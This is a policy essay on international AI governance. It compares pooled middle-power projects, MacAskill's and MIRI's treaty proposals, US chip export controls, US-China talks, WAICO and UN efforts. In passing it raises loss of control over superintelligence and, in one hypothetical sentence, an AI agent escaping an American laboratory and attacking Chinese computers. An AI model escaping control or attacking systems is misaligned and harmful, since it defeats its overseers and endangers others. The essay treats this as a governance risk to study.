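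The proposed partners are "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The proposal has no fixed list of these countries, although its comparison of computing power uses the G7 countries other than the United States. Members would share a few large research centres and contribute money, chips, data or staff. Appointed leaders would run the project day to day, so that it wouldn't have to wait for every government to agree.

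Training costs are the main reason to pool resources. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do, while the cost of running it depends on how much people use it. Partner countries would also pool expert-labelled data, and would bet on new methods and reliability instead of trying to outspend US firms. Abecassis and colleagues think hospitals, banks and governments would pay for AI they could trust and control.

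The blueprint projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from about $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could easily afford that. But these projections extend past trends, and the blueprint's notes cite forecasts of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. According to Reed, Leicht estimates that an allied frontier project would cost around $500 billion in all. Leicht treats such a project as a fallback if bargaining for access fails.

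The other resource figures are less encouraging. The blueprint lists about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined. These counts cover only a fraction of the world's AI chips, but the ratio of nearly 14 to one between the United States and the other six is too large for missing data to explain.

Negele and colleagues give a more sober account of Europe. Two of them, Maximilian Negele and Lucia Velasco, also helped write the blueprint, so the two groups differ more in emphasis than in their facts. RAND Europe published their study in December 2025, and they reissued it in May 2026. They found that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones, that the EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and that its start-ups received about 6% of AI venture funding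 in the first half of 2024. Their research ended in November 2025, but the position of Mistral, the leading European developer, doesn't seem to have improved since. In June 2026 the German researcher Jonas Geiping said it had "fallen far behind", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

The EU's main answer is to build "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It planned up to five by 2027 or 2028, and in November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven, for about €30 billion. If each chip had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have 1.75 million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. On current plans, Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share of the world's computing power will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back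 to just over 5% by 2031, because others are building too.

Pooling would keep countries from paying for the same work several times, but they would still depend on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies on American chips, so the US government could stop the project by blocking chip sales. The partners would therefore need to bargain as a bloc first. Chips may be a better thing to bargain for than access to models, because the United States can cut off a model quickly but would find it hard to take back chips already running in France or Canada.

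Researchers who commented on the June shutdown disagreed about whether Europe should try to build its own frontier models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in models and chips, which she described as an "Airbus moment", after the European aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts, tied to data centre investments and backed by trade threats.

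Much depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. While the gap stays at a few months, most businesses could get by on open-weight models if they lost access to American ones, and a joint project would mainly be insurance against the gap growing. But Lawfare notes that there is no guarantee American or Chinese laboratories will keep publishing strong models, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose publication as models become more dangerous. Cheaper insurance would be to buy enough chips to run the best open-weight models at home, and to train a frontier model only if developers stopped releasing new open-weight ones.

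India has considered both options. After the shutdown, some people there proposed a fund of ₹500 billion a year (about $5 billion) for domestic AI, while others wanted to use open-source and Chinese models more, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

### Countries with nothing to withhold

Most countries have no chip industry, no large market and no spare electricity. Almost none of them were among the roughly 15 countries that briefly had access to Mythos, so they had no access to lose when Washington cut it off.

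The current American offer mainly suits countries that can contribute something. Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on AI supply chains, promises its members technology partnerships and manufacturing jobs. Kazakhstan, which can offer critical minerals and cheap power, joined in June 2026 and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation three weeks later, as Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reported. The US State Department has since said that trusted partners can't also engage substantively in initiatives that advance a competing vision. A poorer country may therefore have to choose between American and Chinese help, and it has little to offer Washington in return for an exception.

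MacAskill's proposal is more generous. Besides their share of the 10% of equity, countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Ghana could easily qualify, since it is unlikely to train a frontier model.

The project divides half of the 10% equally among countries, which gives very small countries oddly large payments per person. If all 193 members of the United Nations took part and the project paid out $1 trillion a year, India would get about $9 billion, or $6 per person. Ghana would get about $470 million, or $13 per person. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would get about $260 million, or $26,000 per person. Dividing the whole 10% by population would give everyone about $12.

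These payments would be welcome, but they are small compared with what a country might lose if AI took over much of the work its people now do for export. The access could matter more than the money, since cheap AI could help doctors, teachers and farmers directly. But the founders could vote to remove a country's good standing, and the project would still control the models. A country could protect itself a little by asking for some benefits in forms that are hard to take back, such as chips on its own soil or copies of safe older models.

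## What would a US-led programme mean for China's participation?

A US-led programme could make American firms more careful without China's help, but it could hold back frontier development only while the US lead lasts, which is a matter of months. China is the only other country with many developers near the frontier. An arrangement covering both countries would include 19 of the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

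Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight. The Chinese government could order its companies to stop publishing new ones, but anyone with enough chips could keep training those already published, including people in countries that have not joined any arrangement.

The US government could try to exclude China and stay ahead, leave room for China to join later, or bring China in from the start. The choice depends largely on how much time a lead gives the US.

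### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a US-led coalition is L months ahead of a Chinese rival that advances at a steady pace, and the coalition slows to a fraction f of that pace. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the coalition makes f months, so the gap shrinks by 1 − f months. The rival catches up after L/(1 − f) months. A six-month lead lasts twelve months if the coalition goes at half speed, and six if it stops.

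Slowing down delays the frontier by the same total amount as stopping. If the coalition has a six-month lead and moves at half speed, it makes six months of progress in the twelve months before the rival catches up, so the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been. A complete stop has the same result. The total delay always equals the lead, L, and the coalition can only choose how to spread it over time.

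The obvious way to get a longer delay is to bring China, the nearest rival, into the coalition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The table applies the formula to that estimate and to the three-to-eight-month range for the current US lead.

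| Who slows down | Lead | Complete stop lasts | Half speed lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, low estimate | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| US firms, high estimate | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| US and Chinese firms | About 24 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the coalition's, which is doubtful because followers train on the leaders' outputs and read their publications. In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal US technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. If a third of the rival's progress came from following the coalition, and that third slowed in proportion to the coalition's own progress, a six-month lead would last nine months if the coalition stopped completely and eighteen if it slowed to half speed.

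That is probably too optimistic. A rival six months behind could keep learning from the leaders' existing work after they stop, and its progress would slow mainly as it drew level. Its reliance on copying may therefore do little to delay it from catching up, although it would then find it harder to pull ahead. The coalition could benefit more by keeping its newest models and methods private before it slowed down, but it would lose the revenue from selling them.

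China might also react by speeding up. If it went 25% faster because it saw an opening, a six-month US lead would disappear in under five months if the US stopped completely. If chip controls instead made China 20% slower, the same lead would last 20 months rather than 12 with the US at half speed. This is a decent argument for trying to keep China out.

### Keeping China out

The United States already follows much of this strategy. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it issued new rules on remote access to chips in other countries. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips in places such as Malaysia. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the rules came out the day President Trump left on a trip to Asia that included a meeting with President Xi Jinping.

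A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-controlled company more than a certain amount of compute. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. At 15,840 units per H100, that is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory uses. The rules can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later rents them to a Chinese company.

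Exclusion needs no treaty with China and no Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and the US can tighten the controls whenever it finds a gap. But it relies on allies' cooperation. Bills in the Senate would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that some senators don't expect them to do so voluntarily.

The larger problem is that a coalition can't both keep its lead and use it to slow down. If making advanced AI safe took six extra months, the coalition's lead might just be long enough. If it took five years, excluding China would fail unless the controls almost halted Chinese progress, which they haven't come close to doing.

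The controls can also provoke retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire that month. Fear of such a reaction may already have weakened the controls. ETV Bharat reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

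### Leaving room for China to join

The project in MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would start without China, on the presumption that the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder, but would later invite it to become an ordinary member. China could also stay outside, but to remain in good standing it would need the project's permission for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations.

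That condition would restrict China little at first. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a three-hundredth of the 10^27 limit. Newer models use more, but Chinese developers could probably keep improving their models for some time without exceeding it. The high limit makes the condition easier for Beijing to accept, but also less useful to everyone else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer staying just under the limit in two years could match a model that would take about nine times as much compute today. The project could lower the limit to compensate, but China would then have less reason to stay in good standing.

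Full membership would be more attractive, because as a member China could legally buy the frontier chips it now has to smuggle or make at home. In return, it would have to accept oversight of its largest training runs, to check that the resulting models couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't specify how this would work, and the obvious methods would put foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

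It is hard to imagine Beijing agreeing to that in a body where the United States could settle most questions alone and China could never become a founder. China might prefer to wait if it expects to overtake the United States, and even if it expects to lose, it would worry about giving its rival a permanent majority. In his comparison of the options, MacAskill acknowledges that a project led by democracies is less likely to include China than one led by the UN, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

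The proposal could still be better than simply excluding China. It would give China a reason to cooperate and a reason not to attack the project, and China has neither if the United States denies it chips regardless of how China behaves. The offer would be more attractive if it came early, while members could still negotiate some of the rules.

### Starting with both countries

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned about advanced AI. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, aims to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They fear that building it with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their agreement would therefore halt progress towards it, potentially for decades, until researchers had solved the main safety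 problems.

The United States and China would lead from the start as the first two members of an Executive Council, which would take all its decisions by consensus. Each could veto the recommendations of the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. The council could add members later. Until then, other countries could attend some of its discussions by invitation but could not vote.

The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations.

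| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a thousandth of MacAskill's, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but any further training of them would have to stay below 10^23 operations.

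To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The threshold is low so that a developer with a small hidden cluster couldn't get far. 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

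Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could live on site, install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. At other sites, they could make up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

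Under this scheme, the council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so while it has only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on other sources of information to make up for this, including satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious, but that would be weak grounds for accusing a nuclear power of cheating.

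The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods and chips would otherwise weaken the limits on compute. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, could achieve what takes 10^24 today. Member countries would ban work on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. They might enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which makes enforcement feasible for large projects, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could be hard to detect.

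Scher and colleagues expected inspectors to concentrate on stopping new training, because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Developers have since reported that their models speed up that research, so this assumption already looks out of date. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

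### Countries that refuse to join

A country that stayed outside MIRI's agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. It could still rent chips in member countries, under supervision. If it tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression.

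These terms are much harsher than MacAskill's. A country such as Brazil could stay out of his project and still receive a share of the profits. Under MIRI's agreement, the same country would have to accept limits that two other governments had set or lose its supply of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that a single violation anywhere could be catastrophic. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower will probably struggle to justify air strikes on a country that never signed.

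The terms are better for China than anything else on offer. It would have the same veto as the United States. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, so China could buy the chips that the United States now denies it, provided that inspectors could monitor them. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both powers. As drafted, this would let China block new machines for TSMC in Taiwan, which the US Senate seems unlikely to ratify.

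Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They suggest working towards it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence.

### What the two governments have agreed

Talks between the two governments have barely reached the first of those stages. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

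Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). A few weeks earlier, he had asked American companies not to slow down, so as to stay ahead of China, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

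The summit formally established the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the value of a hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

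Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports a vaguer account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

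None of this limits what anyone may train. An incident channel could still be useful. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might assume the attack was deliberate without one.

### What China and the UN propose

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. WAICO's stated aims of making AI safe, fair and beneficial fall far short of a limit on training.

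WAICO seems to focus more on widening access to AI than on restraining it. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). He also spoke against stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026, in Greek). This was presumably aimed at US chip controls. Four months later, the US rules on remote access also introduced new licence requirements for chip sales to five countries. These include Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO, which now have another reason to turn to China.

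The UN has the broadest membership but little power over developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The risks listed in the panel's first preliminary report, in July 2026, included superintelligence that could become difficult to control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

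At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in asking member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (Head Topics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will have to pursue this. The proposal is compatible with a US-led start, since the US could offer its own testing rules as a draft, but the published call sets out no consequences for a country that ignored the framework.

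### Would a US-first arrangement draw China in?

In May, Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). On this optimistic view, a government that is behind has more reason to negotiate, and the US can offer chips in return for safety commitments. An American programme that already had rules and inspectors would also give China something definite to join.

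Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, doubts that China wants such a deal. He says that in earlier talks the American experts wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese experts wanted to discuss export controls, and that China's first priority is to catch up. If he is right, being behind makes China more eager to catch up, and it would treat any US-led arrangement as an attempt to keep it behind.

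The events of November fit both views to some extent. Xi gave Trump a very warm welcome two days after the new chip rules came out. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needs to stop the spiral of export controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. So pressure seems to have kept China talking, but it produced no Chinese commitment to limit anything. Both of the responsible Chinese ministries objected to the rules, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, called on Washington to deal with the friction it had introduced, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

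Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested discussing chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere for talks on AI. That might help with incident reporting or military rules. Separating the two would be a mistake in negotiations over a limit on training, because access to chips is the main thing the United States has to offer, and inspectors would need to know where the chips were.

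China's reaction would probably depend on whether the arrangement restrained American firms or only Chinese ones. Chip controls restrain only China, so they can't show that the United States is willing to slow down, but a short US pause could. The one-month pause in one of Forethought's proposals would use up only about a sixth of a six-month lead, and the United States would find out whether China was prepared to do the same.
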